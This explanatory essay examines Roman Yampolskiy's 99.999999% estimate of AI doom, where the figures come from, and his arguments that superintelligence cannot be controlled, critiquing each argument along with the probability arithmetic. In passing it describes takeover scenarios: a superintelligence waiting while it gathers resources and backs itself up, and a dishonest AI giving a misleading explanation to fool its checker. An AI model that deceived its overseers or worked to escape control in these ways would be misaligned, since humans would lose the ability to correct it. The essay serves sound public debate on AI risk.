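# Roman Yampolskiy's near-certain estimate of AI doom (99.999999%)

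## What Yampolskiy said, and what the figures refer to

Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who works on cybersecurity and AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. In his 2024 book, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, he argues that nobody can permanently control a system much smarter than people. Outside his field, he is known mostly for his estimate of the chance that advanced AI will destroy humanity. He considers it almost certain and has put the probability as high as 99.999999%.

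Yampolskiy's figure is a p(doom), short for "probability of doom", which is the probability a person gives to AI causing human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. The exact event varies from speaker to speaker. The term began in online discussion forums around 2009 and spread in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. Yampolskiy's warnings mainly concern superintelligence, meaning an AI system better than all humans in all domains. He and his interviewers often switch between that term and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means an AI system able to do any cognitive task a human can do.

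### Where the numbers come from

Yampolskiy gave the figure himself. On 12 March 2024 he wrote on Twitter/X, "I am at 99.999999%", and linked to PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values*. PauseAI campaigns for a halt to the race for ever more powerful AI. Its list ranks well-known people by their estimates and includes a few other dangers, such as Russian roulette and shark attacks, for comparison. Yampolskiy is now at the top. He gave no argument in his one-line post, and didn't describe the event or say when it would happen, so readers can only suppose that he meant roughly what PauseAI means by doom on its list. Taken at face value, his figure gives humanity a one in 100 million chance of avoiding doom, compared with one in a thousand at 99.9%.

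The number reached the press within weeks, when TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity and we should stop* (April 2024) gave 99.999999% as Yampolskiy's odds of AI "wiping out humanity". The article quotes his remarks to Business Insider, in which he called Elon Musk's estimate of 10 to 20% "a bit too conservative", but the writer seems to have taken the 99.999999% figure from PauseAI's list. The article describes Yann LeCun, then at Meta, in nearly the same words as the list does, as one of three "godfathers of AI", who thinks doom less likely than an asteroid. The figure therefore probably comes from the March post, by way of the list.

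Most people who have heard of the estimate associate it with the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Roman Yampolskiy*, a long interview released on 2 June 2024. In his introduction, Fridman says the engineers he talks to put the probability of AGI killing all humans at around 1 to 20%, and he places Yampolskiy at "99.99 and many more nines percent". That phrase is Fridman's, though it is commonly attributed to Yampolskiy.

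Fridman then opens by asking for the probability that superintelligent AI "will destroy all human civilization". Yampolskiy asks, "What's the timeframe?", and Fridman suggests a hundred years. Yampolskiy answers with an argument instead of a number. He says controlling a superintelligence would take a "perpetual safety machine", which he thinks is impossible in the same way as a perpetual motion machine. Developers may do a good job with the next few models, he says, but the systems keep learning, modifying themselves and encountering people who mean harm, and with an existential risk "you only get one chance". He then rewords Fridman's question, asking what the chances are of creating the most complex software ever "on the first try with zero bugs" and keeping it that way for a hundred years or more. Fridman does not press him for a figure.

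Yampolskiy doesn't volunteer a probability of doom in the two hours that follow, either. He says "99.9" once, about seventy minutes in, but as a figure for how safe a system might be. He is discussing formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check that software does what its designers intended, and says that proofs can get us to 99.9 and more resources can get us closer, but never to a hundred. The closest he comes to stating a probability of anything else is when Fridman asks whether we live in a computer simulation, and he answers, "I know never to say 100%, but pretty close to that."

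Altchek nevertheless reported in Business Insider that Yampolskiy had told Fridman the chance of extinction was 99.9% "within the next hundred years" (*Why this AI researcher thinks there's a 99.9% chance AI wipes us out*, June 2024). The hundred years came from Fridman's prompt, but the 99.9% figure does not appear in that exchange. Fridman also asked about the destruction of civilization, which is broader than extinction. Altchek's account of the argument about bug-free software is fair.

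She may still have been roughly right about his opinion, because in later interviews Yampolskiy let similar numbers stand when hosts put them to him. In July 2025, Joe Rogan told him "yours is, like, 99.9", according to Speak's *#2345*, a machine transcript of the episode. Yampolskiy responded, "It's another way of saying we can't control superintelligence indefinitely." In Digital Disruption's *Roman Yampolskiy*, an interview from mid-2025 or later, Geoff Nielson asked whether 99.99% was right for an extinction-level event in the next hundred years, or whether he was missing a couple of nines. "Keep adding nines," said Yampolskiy. He explained that he keeps meeting people who expect doom for reasons independent of his, and that each such meeting should logically add another nine. This reply comes close to endorsing a specific number, event and time frame, though Nielson supplied all three.

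The figures from 2026 are less well sourced. VladTV's *AI Has a 99.9% Chance of Wiping Out Humanity* (19 June 2026) gives the number in its headline, but the summary underneath attributes no probability to Yampolskiy. VladTV posted the full interview a week later under the same headline. In September, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) stated that he "has put the chances at 99.99%", without saying when or where. Fridman and Nielson had both used that number in front of him or about him, but Axios does not link its figure to either.

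| Date | Figure | Whose words | Event | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 99.999999% | Yampolskiy | Unstated; link to PauseAI's list | None |
| April 2024 | 99.999999% | TechRadar | AI wiping out humanity | None |
| June 2024 | "99.99 and many more nines" | Fridman | AGI killing all humans | "Eventually" |
| June 2024 | 99.9% | Altchek | Human extinction | 100 years |
| July 2025 | 99.9 | Rogan; Yampolskiy reinterprets it | Loss of control, as Yampolskiy puts it | Indefinite |
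| Mid-2025 or later | 99.99% | Nielson; Yampolskiy says to add nines | Extinction-level event | 100 years |
| June 2026 | 99.9% | VladTV headline | AI wiping out humanity | None |
| September 2026 | 99.99% | Axios | Unstated | None |

### Which outcomes count as doom

Fridman asked Yampolskiy whether his biggest concern was literal extinction, and Yampolskiy named three kinds of bad outcome. The first two are existential risk (X-risk), in which everyone is dead, and suffering risk (S-risk), in which everyone wishes they were dead. To this usual pair he adds "ikigai risk", after the Japanese word for what makes life worth living. He explains ikigai as work that a person is good at, that earns money and that society needs. If machines do every job better, people may survive but lose what gives their lives meaning. He also described a future in which humans are safe and alive but decide nothing,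 "like animals in a zoo".

On Digital Disruption, Yampolskiy called loss of meaning the mildest of these outcomes and mass suffering the worst. He considered mass suffering worse than extinction because a system that tortured people might also be able to extend their lives.

The figures differ in how many of these outcomes they cover. The 99.9% Altchek reports is for extinction alone; she reports the other outcomes separately, without a number. PauseAI's definition, in its present wording, is much wider. It covers "very bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)", most often AI taking over from humanity, but also a pandemic that kills a large part of the population or a social collapse after a cyberattack. The zoo would count as a takeover under that definition. It would also count under the explanation Yampolskiy gave Rogan, in which the 99.9% stands for the impossibility of keeping control. Loss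 of meaning is harder to place, because a society could in principle keep control of its machines and still have nothing left for people to do.

The size of the number depends on which event it refers to. For a superintelligence to cause extinction, humans would have to lose control of it or someone would have to use it to kill, but humans could also lose control and survive. A person could therefore consistently give 99.9% to humans losing control and much less to humans dying out. Fridman made a related point in the interview, guessing that most of the undesirable futures would not involve death. Yampolskiy did not dispute this. He replied with his list and added that something a thousand times smarter than us might do things for reasons we cannot comprehend.

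Yampolskiy himself has suggested giving each person a private virtual universe, to avoid having to reconcile the values of eight billion people. He calls it a "glorified video game" in which someone else takes care of the player's needs. From outside that might look a lot like the zoo, but for him it differs because in a personal universe "you decide what happens". Across most of the list, he fears people losing that power to decide, most finally through extinction.

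### The hundred years and the arrival of AGI

A hundred-year horizon sets the time by which the catastrophe would have to happen. It is easy to confuse with a forecast of when AGI will arrive, which Yampolskiy treats very differently.

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Yampolskiy was tentative about when AGI would arrive. "I don't know for sure," he said, then cited prediction markets, which in June 2024 forecast 2026. He had heard the same from the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so "maybe we're two years away". When Fridman objected that it might take decades, Yampolskiy, whose conclusion does not depend on the date, was happy to accept that if it was their only disagreement.

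He also thinks there could be a delay between the arrival of a dangerous system and any disaster. He told Fridman that a young superintelligence might wait a long time while it gathers resources and backs itself up ("give it a decade"). To Rogan he described an even slower process, in which AI makes itself useful and people gradually hand over control "without ever voting on it". So if AGI arrived on schedule and years passed without a disaster, that would not contradict his forecast.

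In his later interviews, the predicted dates for AGI got later as time passed. On Rogan's show in July 2025, he said that prediction markets and leading people at the top labs put AGI "two, three years away", which means 2027 or 2028. Yampolskiy joked about the pattern, saying that for fifty years everyone had said twenty years, and since the GPT models came out everyone has said two. On Digital Disruption, he gave the experts' range as two to five years. *These Are The Only 5 Jobs That Will Remain In 2030* (2025), a September episode of The Diary Of A CEO, also has a date in its title, but for the disappearance of most jobs.

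Only the 2026 date has arrived, and whether the markets were right depends on the definition of AGI. Yampolskiy told Fridman that, averaged over common human tasks, the systems of 2024 were already smarter than an average person, and that "under that definition we have it". He told Rogan that a computer scientist from the 1970s, shown today's systems, would say that AGI had arrived. If AGI must be able to do any cognitive task a human can, 2026 looks too early. Axios still described AGI as something to come in September 2026. *My AI Opinions*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2034. Yampolskiy acknowledged to Rogan that the forecast of two or three years came with "no specific definition" of what was supposed to happen.

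### If superintelligence comes

Many of Yampolskiy's bleakest statements are conditional. He told Fridman that "if we create general superintelligences," he sees no good long-term outcome for humanity, and that "the only way to win this game is not to play it." A probability of doom that assumes superintelligence is built differs from an overall p(doom), which also depends on how likely it is to be built. For example, someone who gives 99.999999% to catastrophe once superintelligence exists, but only 90% to anyone ever building it, has an overall probability of catastrophe from superintelligence of about 90%.

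Yampolskiy does not always make his estimate conditional on general superintelligence being built. When Nielson asked why his figure was not 100%, he gave two reasons. His argument might contain a mistake that someone will discover, or humanity might be smart enough to settle for advanced AI tools and never build a general superintelligence, to which he gave "a very small likelihood". If the second reason helps keep the figure below 100%, the figure must be an overall probability. In the March 2024 post, he did not indicate which kind he meant.

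All this makes the forecast nearly impossible to score. Judging a forecaster normally requires many predictions, so that someone can check how often the events given a 90% chance happened. Here there is a single event, and nobody could check the result after extinction. If people were still alive and in charge of their affairs a hundred years after the interview with Nielson, that would count heavily against the version Nielson put to Yampolskiy. But if nobody had built a superintelligence by then, the conditional claim would remain untested, and "long-term" has no deadline. If machines managed a comfortable human population, that would count as doom by the standard Yampolskiy gave Rogan but as survival by Altchek's.

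Near the end of their conversation, Fridman asked Yampolskiy to imagine looking back after a hundred years, finding that he had been wrong, and explaining why. Yampolskiy suggested a catastrophe that stopped the development of advanced microchips, a new way of building AI without neural networks that somehow escapes the problems he describes, or aliens who hand over a friendly superintelligence. The first would only mean that the condition for his estimate had not been met. "I could be wrong," he had said just before. "I've been wrong before." He told Fridman that his dream is for someone to pick up one of his papers or the book and show where he went wrong.

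## Why Yampolskiy holds that superintelligence cannot be controlled

Yampolskiy expects doom because he thinks no method could ever keep a superintelligence fully and permanently under safe human control. He set out the argument in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) and returned to it in the 2024 book. The book's chapters draw on several short technical papers, where the premises are easier to see.

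### The problem and its hardest case

Researchers have defined the control problem in many ways, from building AIs that don't do "nasty things" to giving a machine human values. Yampolskiy collected a few dozen of these definitions and condensed them into the question of how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". A solution must provide both safety and control, and most of his argument is about the conflict between them.

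He then narrows the question to its hardest version, a superintelligence capable of recursive self-improvement, which means it repeatedly redesigns itself to become more capable. Cryptographers also study worst cases, because a method that handles the worst case will handle easier ones. That is a good reason to start with the worst case when looking for a solution, but a weaker one when trying to prove impossibility, since easier cases may be solvable even if the worst case is not. Yampolskiy accepts this. He calls a simple tic-tac-toe program fully controllable and leaves the cases in between for future work, but he expects that technical progress will eventually require us to face the hardest case.

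His conclusion also depends on how good the control has to be. Yampolskiy sets out to show that nobody can have both safety and control "with 100% certainty", and he holds that where extinction is possible "there is no such thing as partial safety". Someone willing to accept a small remaining risk could agree with all his proofs and still think superintelligence can be controlled well enough.

### Four ways to stop a car

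Yampolskiy illustrates the types of control with a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car takes the order literally and stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it uses common sense and stops on the shoulder. Under aligned control, it guesses why the passenger wants to stop, probably to use a toilet, and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to the gym without waiting for an order, because it believes they would benefit from a workout.

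Each successive car makes more of the decision itself. People give orders that are mistaken, contradictory or malicious, so an AI that always obeys them isn't safe. An AI that overrides bad orders may be safer, but then the AI is in charge. Yampolskiy concludes that humanity can be "either protected or respected, but not both". He compares being protected to being a baby, whose parents look after it but don't take instructions from it.

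He offers a proof that explicit control is impossible, modelled on the self-referential sentence Kurt Gödel used to show that mathematics contains unprovable statements. In the proof, an AI is given the order "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to follow the order. So there is always at least one order the AI cannot follow.

This doesn't tell us much about danger, since a car that can't make sense of "Disobey!" can still stop whenever someone asks. Yampolskiy conceded much of this a year later in *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey he wrote with Mario Brcic. They list uncontrollability as proved, though not rigorously, "under degenerate conditions", and point out that the proof covers only explicit control. By the same reasoning, nobody can control another human, or even themselves. They leave the other three types of control to further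 research.

In arguing against delegated control, Yampolskiy mainly criticizes a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who is also very pessimistic, that an AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. Yampolskiy objects that such an AI would serve some improved future version of humanity, and that present-day people might be rewired or replaced to match it. He adds that an adviser with exactly our values wouldn't be much use, so a useful one must have different values, which makes it unsafe. This step looks weak to me, because a doctor and a patient can both want the patient to be healthy, and the doctor is still useful because she knows more medicine.

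His better point is that a machine can agree with us completely and still be the one deciding. But he says in the same paper that losing control "doesn't necessarily mean existential risk", so this half of the dilemma leads more directly to humans living as if in a zoo than to extinction. He gives no separate proof for implicit and aligned control, which he treats as compromises that lose some safety and some control. He doesn't say how much, and the car that stops on the shoulder seems to lose very little of either.

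### Predicting a smarter agent

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues that people can't "precisely and consistently" predict what a superintelligence will do, even if they know its final goal. If they could, they could refuse to build the dangerous ones. He reasons that a person who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could also make those decisions, and so would be equally smart. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no such person exists.

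Chess is an example for both sides. The developers of Deep Blue, IBM's superhuman chess computer, didn't know which moves it would choose, but they could predict that it would try to win, and it did. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, whom Yampolskiy quotes, think people may be able to inspect a smarter agent's design and predict the consequences of running it. Yampolskiy accepts much of this. He writes that we can typically predict a system's overall behaviour without knowing the steps, and that this lets us make AI safer, though never 100% safe. Brcic and Yampolskiy later asked how much predictability, short of perfection, would be enough, but did not answer.

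Outside a game, though, there are infinitely many paths to any goal, and Yampolskiy thinks most of them have harmful side effects. So even if we know that a system will succeed, we don't know whether we would survive. He told Fridman that squirrels planning to kill humans would never consider the methods humans could come up with, and that our lists of AI dangers are limited in the same way. This is a serious reply to the chess example, because a forecast that a system is safe has to cover side effects too. But he would find it hard to argue that a superintelligence is completely unpredictable. If it were, people couldn't predict that it would be a disaster, and he himself predicts the outcome without knowing the moves.

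### Explaining its decisions

Another way to keep control would be to have the system explain its decisions. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) says that some decisions have no explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. His example is a neural network that approves or rejects loans based on a hundred facts about each applicant. A full explanation would list all hundred facts and all the network's weights, and nobody would learn much from it. A short one would name the one or two most important facts, but the others also contributed, and the decision might have been different without them.

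Yampolskiy uses data compression to argue that an AI cannot fully explain all of its decisions. There are 2^N strings of N bits but only 2^N − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. If an explanation is a compressed copy of the model and its data, some decisions will have no shorter exact explanation. An AI could limit itself to decisions it can explain, but he thinks it would then make worse decisions.

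The counting argument shows that incompressible strings exist. It doesn't show that the decisions that matter for safety are among them, and Brcic and Yampolskiy mark unexplainability as not proved. Newer work gives it a firmer basis. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that, apart from small terms,

expected log perplexity + length of the explanation ≥ complexity of the environment.

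Perplexity measures how badly an AI predicts the right outputs, so a good AI has low perplexity. The complexity of the environment is the average length of the shortest program that turns an input into its output. When this complexity is high, an AI that performs well must have an explanation too long for a person to read and remember. This applies to completely faithful explanations, from which someone could reconstruct the AI's behaviour to any precision. Suzuki and Wang advise researchers to explain only the parts of an AI's behaviour that matter for the application, and governments to assume that explanations will always be incomplete.

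Whether a partial explanation is enough depends on who chooses what it includes. Brcic and Yampolskiy note that many simplified explanations can fit the same decision, and that a checker without the full computation can't tell which is true. A dishonest AI could pick one that made a harmful decision look kind, and it would get better at this as it understood the checker better. Brcic and Yampolskiy only sketch a proof, but people already mislead one another this way in courts and politics.

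Researchers can look inside a system instead of relying on what it says. A single neuron in a network can respond to several unrelated concepts, but researchers at Anthropic have found ways to separate this mixed activity into features, many of which stand for one recognizable concept. Their work makes the networks look less like the "black boxes" of Yampolskiy's 2019 paper. It doesn't refute him, because he denied only that a single human could ever absorb a whole network. He has told Fridman that researchers were making progress on parts of one.

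### Checking that it is safe

A proof that an AI system is safe might remove the need to understand the whole system, but the proof would need a verifier, meaning a person, community or program that checks whether a proof or a piece of software is correct. Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, argues that verifiers make mistakes too, so each one needs another to check it, and so on without end. In practice the chain usually stops at a human, whose brain nobody knows how to verify. More checking makes an error less likely but never gives certainty.

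This applies to all of mathematics, and mathematicians still manage to work despite it. Yampolskiy says that repeated checking should give us "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for", which is a large concession for someone arguing that control is impossible. He also notes in the acknowledgements that his own argument is subject to unverifiability and so "is certainly not guaranteed to be correct, but probably is".

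Yampolskiy described the problem to Fridman as a catch-22 in which you need a system already proven safe to verify a new one of equal or greater complexity. Computer-checked mathematics gives some reason to doubt this. AlphaProof, an AI system from Google DeepMind, solved problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs that a computer checked. A program that checks a formal proof step by step can be much simpler than the system that found the proof, so a verifier can sometimes check the work of a far more capable system.

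Human safety, however, lacks the exact definitions that mathematics has. Yampolskiy told Fridman that we don't know how to prove things about "states of humans in the physical world". Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and others address this difficulty in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They propose giving an AI a world model, which describes how its actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects, and a verifier, which checks that the AI meets the specification according to the model. The model can be incomplete and can err on the side of caution by overestimating what might happen. The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of the AI violating the specification.

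Yampolskiy praised the work when Fridman asked him about it. He said he had proposed formal verification himself in 2011, but he now thinks anything short of 100% certainty is not enough for a system making a billion decisions a second for a century. He also said someone would have to verify the hardware, the communication channel with humans and the world model. The first objection only partly applies, because the proposal allows for a limit on the risk instead of certainty. The second is harder to answer, since that limit is only as reliable as the world model used to calculate it.

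Self-improvement adds to the difficulty. A proof about a program covers the code as it stood at the time, and may no longer apply once the system rewrites itself. Yampolskiy told Fridman that the system could even store parts of its code elsewhere. He once described a new proof for every version as the ideal, but Löb's theorem implies that a consistent formal system cannot in general prove its own soundness. An AI may therefore be unable to verify a successor that reasons as it does. An outside checker with stronger assumptions can get around this, but then people need a reason to trust those assumptions.

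### Arbitrary programs and chosen designs

The best-known impossibility results in Yampolskiy's 2020 paper come from computer science. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that used it to predict whether the second program would stop, and then did the opposite. Rice's theorem extends this halting problem to every non-trivial property of what programs do, meaning any that some programs have and others lack. Safety is one of these, so no universal safety test exists. A proof by Alfonseca and colleagues, which Yampolskiy quotes, takes any program and adds an instruction to harm people as soon as it stops. A perfect detector of harm would then also reveal whether the original program stops, which is impossible in general.

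All these results concern a single test that has to work on every program. They don't rule out writing a particular program and proving it safe, just as programmers can prove that a particular program stops. Yampolskiy agrees that this is correct in theory. He quotes Russell, who says that "we would be toast" if the task were to control a machine that might as well have come from outer space, but that fortunately it isn't.

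Yampolskiy replies that the first AGI will probably not come from safety-minded researchers. Some 10,000 people attend a leading machine learning conference, he writes, and perhaps 100 go to its safety workshop, so safety-minded researchers have about a 1% chance of building AGI first. If they are ten times as productive as the others, their chance rises to about 9%, which leaves a 91% chance of an "arbitrary AI". This argument rests on a guess from conference attendance rather than on a theorem. A system built by people indifferent to safety is also not arbitrary in the sense of Rice's theorem, because it is still one particular program that others can study, though the work may be very hard. To rule out control in the remaining 9% of cases, Yampolskiy has to rely on his other arguments.

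LeCun, who thinks an asteroid is more likely to wipe us out, argues that people control AI's risks because they build it and decide what it becomes. Yampolskiy told Fridman that this was true of older expert systems, in which programmers wrote the rules by hand. Today, he said, developers set up a model, give it data and computing power, and "water this plant". If training takes six months, he said, it takes another two or three years to find out basically what the model can do. LeCun is right that developers choose the training data and whether to release the model, but they don't choose everything it does. OpenAI has published cases of its AI systems misbehaving in ways it did not intend.

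Yudkowsky objects to the word "impossible" in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes at length. Anyone who says that friendly AI is impossible is making a claim about every possible mind design, including those nobody has thought of, and one counterexample would refute it. People once said the same about heavier-than-air flight. Yudkowsky says "impossible" can mean either that there is a mathematical proof from stated axioms or, more loosely, "I can't see any way to do that." Yampolskiy says he is after the first kind. But his proofs cover paradoxical orders, arbitrary programs and perfect prediction, while his conclusion is that no safe design for a superintelligence exists. To reach that broader conclusion, he relies on the number of known limits, expert opinion and the history of AI failures. These are decent evidence that the problem is hard, but they support "impossible" only in the looser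 sense.

### The perpetual safety machine

Yampolskiy implied a stronger claim when he compared controlling superintelligence to building a perpetual motion machine in conversation with Fridman. An engineer can reject a perpetual motion machine without seeing the design, because the conservation of energy rules out any machine that produces work from nothing. For the analogy to hold, some law would have to rule out every method of controlling superintelligence.

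The best candidate in Yampolskiy's 2020 paper for a law that rules out control is the law of requisite variety, from the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby. Roughly stated, a controller needs at least as many different responses as there are different disturbances to correct. Ashby compared the law to the conservation of energy, which rules out perpetual motion. Conant and Ashby proved a related theorem, that the simplest optimal controller must contain a model of whatever it controls. Yampolskiy reasons that people can't control a superintelligence because they can't model it.

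But as Brcic and Yampolskiy observe, that theorem is about optimal controllers, and a good enough controller need not be optimal. A thermostat keeps a room warm without a model of the air currents. People can also use other machines to add to their own responses. Yampolskiy answers that the controlling machine would have to be at least as smart as the superintelligence, so people would first have to control that machine, which raises the same problem again. His answer assumes that a controller must always be at least as smart as what it controls, which is the point in dispute.

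Yampolskiy relies on the generalization that less intelligent agents can't permanently control more intelligent ones. Nobody has had a superintelligence to test it on, so it isn't an established law like the conservation of energy. The word "perpetual" also introduces a different argument, that even a small risk adds up over a long enough time, but how fast it adds up depends on the size of the risk.

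### Who has to prove it

Neither side has a proof about superintelligence in general, so Yampolskiy thinks the people who want to build it should have to supply one. In the 2020 paper, he writes that computer scientists normally make sure a problem is solvable before they spend resources on it, and that he found no rigorous argument that controlling superintelligence is. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he compared AI companies with car and drug manufacturers, who must show that a product is safe before they sell it. He thinks AI companies should either prove that humans can control a superintelligence indefinitely or agree not to build one. He would pause development until they had certain capabilities, such as explaining everything about a system and predicting its intermediate steps. He said that if he is right that these are impossible, the pause becomes a permanent ban.

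Given the stakes, it seems reasonable to ask developers to prove safety first, but this is a stricter standard than the one for drugs. Drug companies show safety through trials, and regulators approve drugs with known side effects without requiring proof that a drug will never harm anyone. A rule about who must provide the proof also doesn't tell us how likely control is to fail. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher quoted in the 2020 paper, says that clean algorithmic problems usually turn out to be solvable within ten years or provably impossible, and that early failures are not much evidence of how hard they are. On this view, the lack of a method today is a better reason to wait than to conclude that there will never be one. Yampolskiy is less patient with the field's record, and told Fridman that a safety paper will often propose a toy solution and point out ten new problems found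 along the way.

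## Whether the argument supports so many nines

Even if Yampolskiy is right that nobody can keep a superintelligence under perfect control forever, that alone doesn't make catastrophe 99.999999% likely, or even 99.9% likely, because failures of control might be rare, small, or far in the future. He gets from imperfect control to near-certain doom by arguing that even a tiny risk will eventually lead to disaster if people take it often enough.

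### A billion decisions a second

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Yampolskiy argued that safety might reach 99.9% but never 100%, so a system making a billion decisions a second for a hundred years would eventually go wrong.

A century lasts about 3.16 billion seconds, so the system makes N ≈ 3.16 × 10^18 decisions. Let q be the chance that any one of them is a fatal error, meaning an error that leads to catastrophe. The system avoids a fatal error on one decision with probability 1 − q, and on all of them with probability (1 − q)^N. The probability of catastrophe is therefore

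P = 1 − (1 − q)^N.

The table gives the error rate behind each probability, and the constant yearly risk that would produce the same result.

| Catastrophe within 100 years | Chance of a fatal error per decision | Constant risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.2 × 10^−21 | 0.01% |
| 50% | 2.2 × 10^−19 | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 2.2 × 10^−18 | 6.7% |
| 99.999999% | 5.8 × 10^−18 | 16.8% |

Raising q by a factor of about 1,800 takes the formula's result from 1% to 99.999999%. Nobody has measured q for a superintelligence or could claim to know it to within a factor of 1,800, so the formula can give anything from a small risk to near-certainty, depending on the value guessed for q.

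Yampolskiy's 99.9% figure was about mathematical proofs that a system is safe. A proof is either right or wrong, and if it is right and covers everything it needs to, the system makes no fatal errors. A 0.1% chance that the proof is wrong therefore adds at most 0.1% to the risk, however many decisions the system makes. The formula instead assumes that errors are independent from one decision to the next. If each decision were only 99.9% safe, a fatal error would come after about a thousand decisions, or a millionth of a second.

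Yampolskiy can reply that he expects the system to keep rewriting itself, and a proof about one version may not cover the next. If every version needed a new proof with its own independent 0.1% chance of a fatal flaw, the risk would reach 63% after 1,000 versions and 99.999999% after about 18,400. This argument supports him better than the one about a billion decisions, but the result depends on the number of versions, which nobody knows either.

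The formula also assumes that q stays constant and that nobody can recover from a fatal error. Fridman questioned the second assumption when he said it was a big leap from an AI doing something unintended to an AI destroying civilization. Yampolskiy answered that the damage is proportionate to what a system can do. That is a good reason to expect worse accidents from more capable systems, but a system's capabilities limit how much damage it can do without determining how much it usually does, and a system able to kill everyone could also make minor mistakes.

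Yampolskiy told Fridman he was less concerned about random slips than about a system that behaves well, learns something new and later changes its mind, as people sometimes do when they gain power. We can't infer much about that risk from the number of decisions, because a system with bad intentions might need only a few to cause a catastrophe, while one with settled good intentions might make all 3 × 10^18 without causing one.

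### Adding up the years

The same reasoning works with years in place of decisions. A hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe in each period, given that none has happened yet. If the yearly hazard is a constant h, the probability of surviving a century is (1 − h)^100, which gives the last column of the table. A 99.999999% chance of catastrophe within the century requires a yearly hazard of almost exactly one in six, the same risk as a round of Russian roulette.

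Any constant risk of catastrophe makes it certain eventually. At 0.01% a year, the cumulative chance reaches 50% after about 6,900 years. Yampolskiy's phrase "perpetual safety machine" is persuasive largely for this reason, since almost nothing stays safe forever. He made a similar argument in September 2026 on Nate Hagens's podcast, The Great Simplification. After people lose control of AI, he said, "it's a question of time before it decides to do something with us."

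But the hazard may not stay constant. Suppose it starts at 1% and shrinks by a tenth each year, to 0.9%, then 0.81%. The total chance of catastrophe is then about 10%, however long people wait. If it starts at 10% and shrinks at the same rate, the total is about 64%. Catastrophe is certain in the long run only if the yearly hazards add up without limit.

So the estimate depends heavily on whether the danger grows or fades. It might fade if developers learn from near misses, or if the first few years are the riskiest. Yampolskiy expects it to grow. He told Fridman that defenders can keep up for a while, but that the gap in intelligence eventually becomes too big, and an attacker needs to find only one weakness. He doesn't expect people to learn much from accidents either. He compares accidents to vaccines, because surviving each one makes people more willing to carry on. If he is right, a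 very high long-run figure is reasonable, but the hundred-year figure still depends on how fast the danger grows.

### From building it to catastrophe

Doom requires at least three steps: someone has to build a superintelligence, people have to lose control of it, and the loss of control has to lead to catastrophe. If each step has a 99% chance of happening, given the ones before it, the chance of all three is about 97%. For that chance to reach 99.999999%, each step could have only about a one in 300 million chance of not happening.

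*Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a review of a book co-written by Yudkowsky, objects to near-certainty because everyone dies only if none of the things that would block doom happen. Bates makes a related statistical point in *Dissolving AI Risk*. When a forecaster multiplies the probabilities of several uncertain steps, one low value is enough to make the product low, and intuition tends to miss this.

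Anyone can make a forecast look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps. Five steps at 90% each multiply to only 59%. A step can also happen in more than one way. If one company decides not to build a superintelligence, another may, and Yampolskiy thinks a system has many ways to escape control. We can't get the probability of doom from the three steps, but we can use them to see how confident a person has to be about each one to reach eight nines.

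The third and last step looks the hardest to be so confident about. Yampolskiy conceded in 2020 that people could lose control and survive. When Nielson asked him on Digital Disruption whether people and a superintelligence might coexist, he said they could, but only if the superintelligence decided to keep people around. He said it might instead cool the planet to run its servers more efficiently, or turn it into fuel. But Yampolskiy also argues that nobody can predict what a superintelligence will do, so he should find it hard to rule out, at odds of 100 million to one, that it will leave people alone. If doom includes the loss of control itself, this objection fails, because the third step is then true by definition.

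The first step could also fail, for example through the halt to chipmaking that Yampolskiy mentioned to Fridman. For an overall figure of 99.999999%, the combined probability of all such escapes must be below one in 100 million. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) cites an expert estimate of about one in a billion a year for a large asteroid impact. If superintelligence is ten years away, the chance of such an impact before then is about one in 100 million, which reaches the limit even without counting other risks such as nuclear war.

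The estimate also leaves almost no room for the permanent ban that Yampolskiy advocates. A one-in-a-million chance of such a ban would cap his overall figure at 99.9999%. In 2024 he told Fridman that he didn't for a second expect anyone to heed his message. By September 2026 he saw what he called positive signs. He told Hagens that the US government had banned a few models, that the leaders of top labs had suggested they might be open to pausing, and that perhaps 1,200 lab workers had asked the government for a way to slow down. These signs are hard to reconcile with a chance of less than one in 100 million, though they don't make a ban likely.

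An estimate that assumes superintelligence will be built doesn't need to allow for an asteroid or a ban preventing it. It still needs to allow for the possibility that a safe design exists, because the argument that none does could be mistaken.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues were mainly concerned with experts who call a disaster extremely unlikely. Such an expert, they argue, is really giving the probability of the disaster on the assumption that the argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

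P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the report is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is. The reader should then put the chance of catastrophe at just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the point to physics experiments, citing a speaker at a conference on global catastrophes who mentioned probabilities below 10^−40. The chance of an error in the reasoning behind such a small number is far larger than the number itself.

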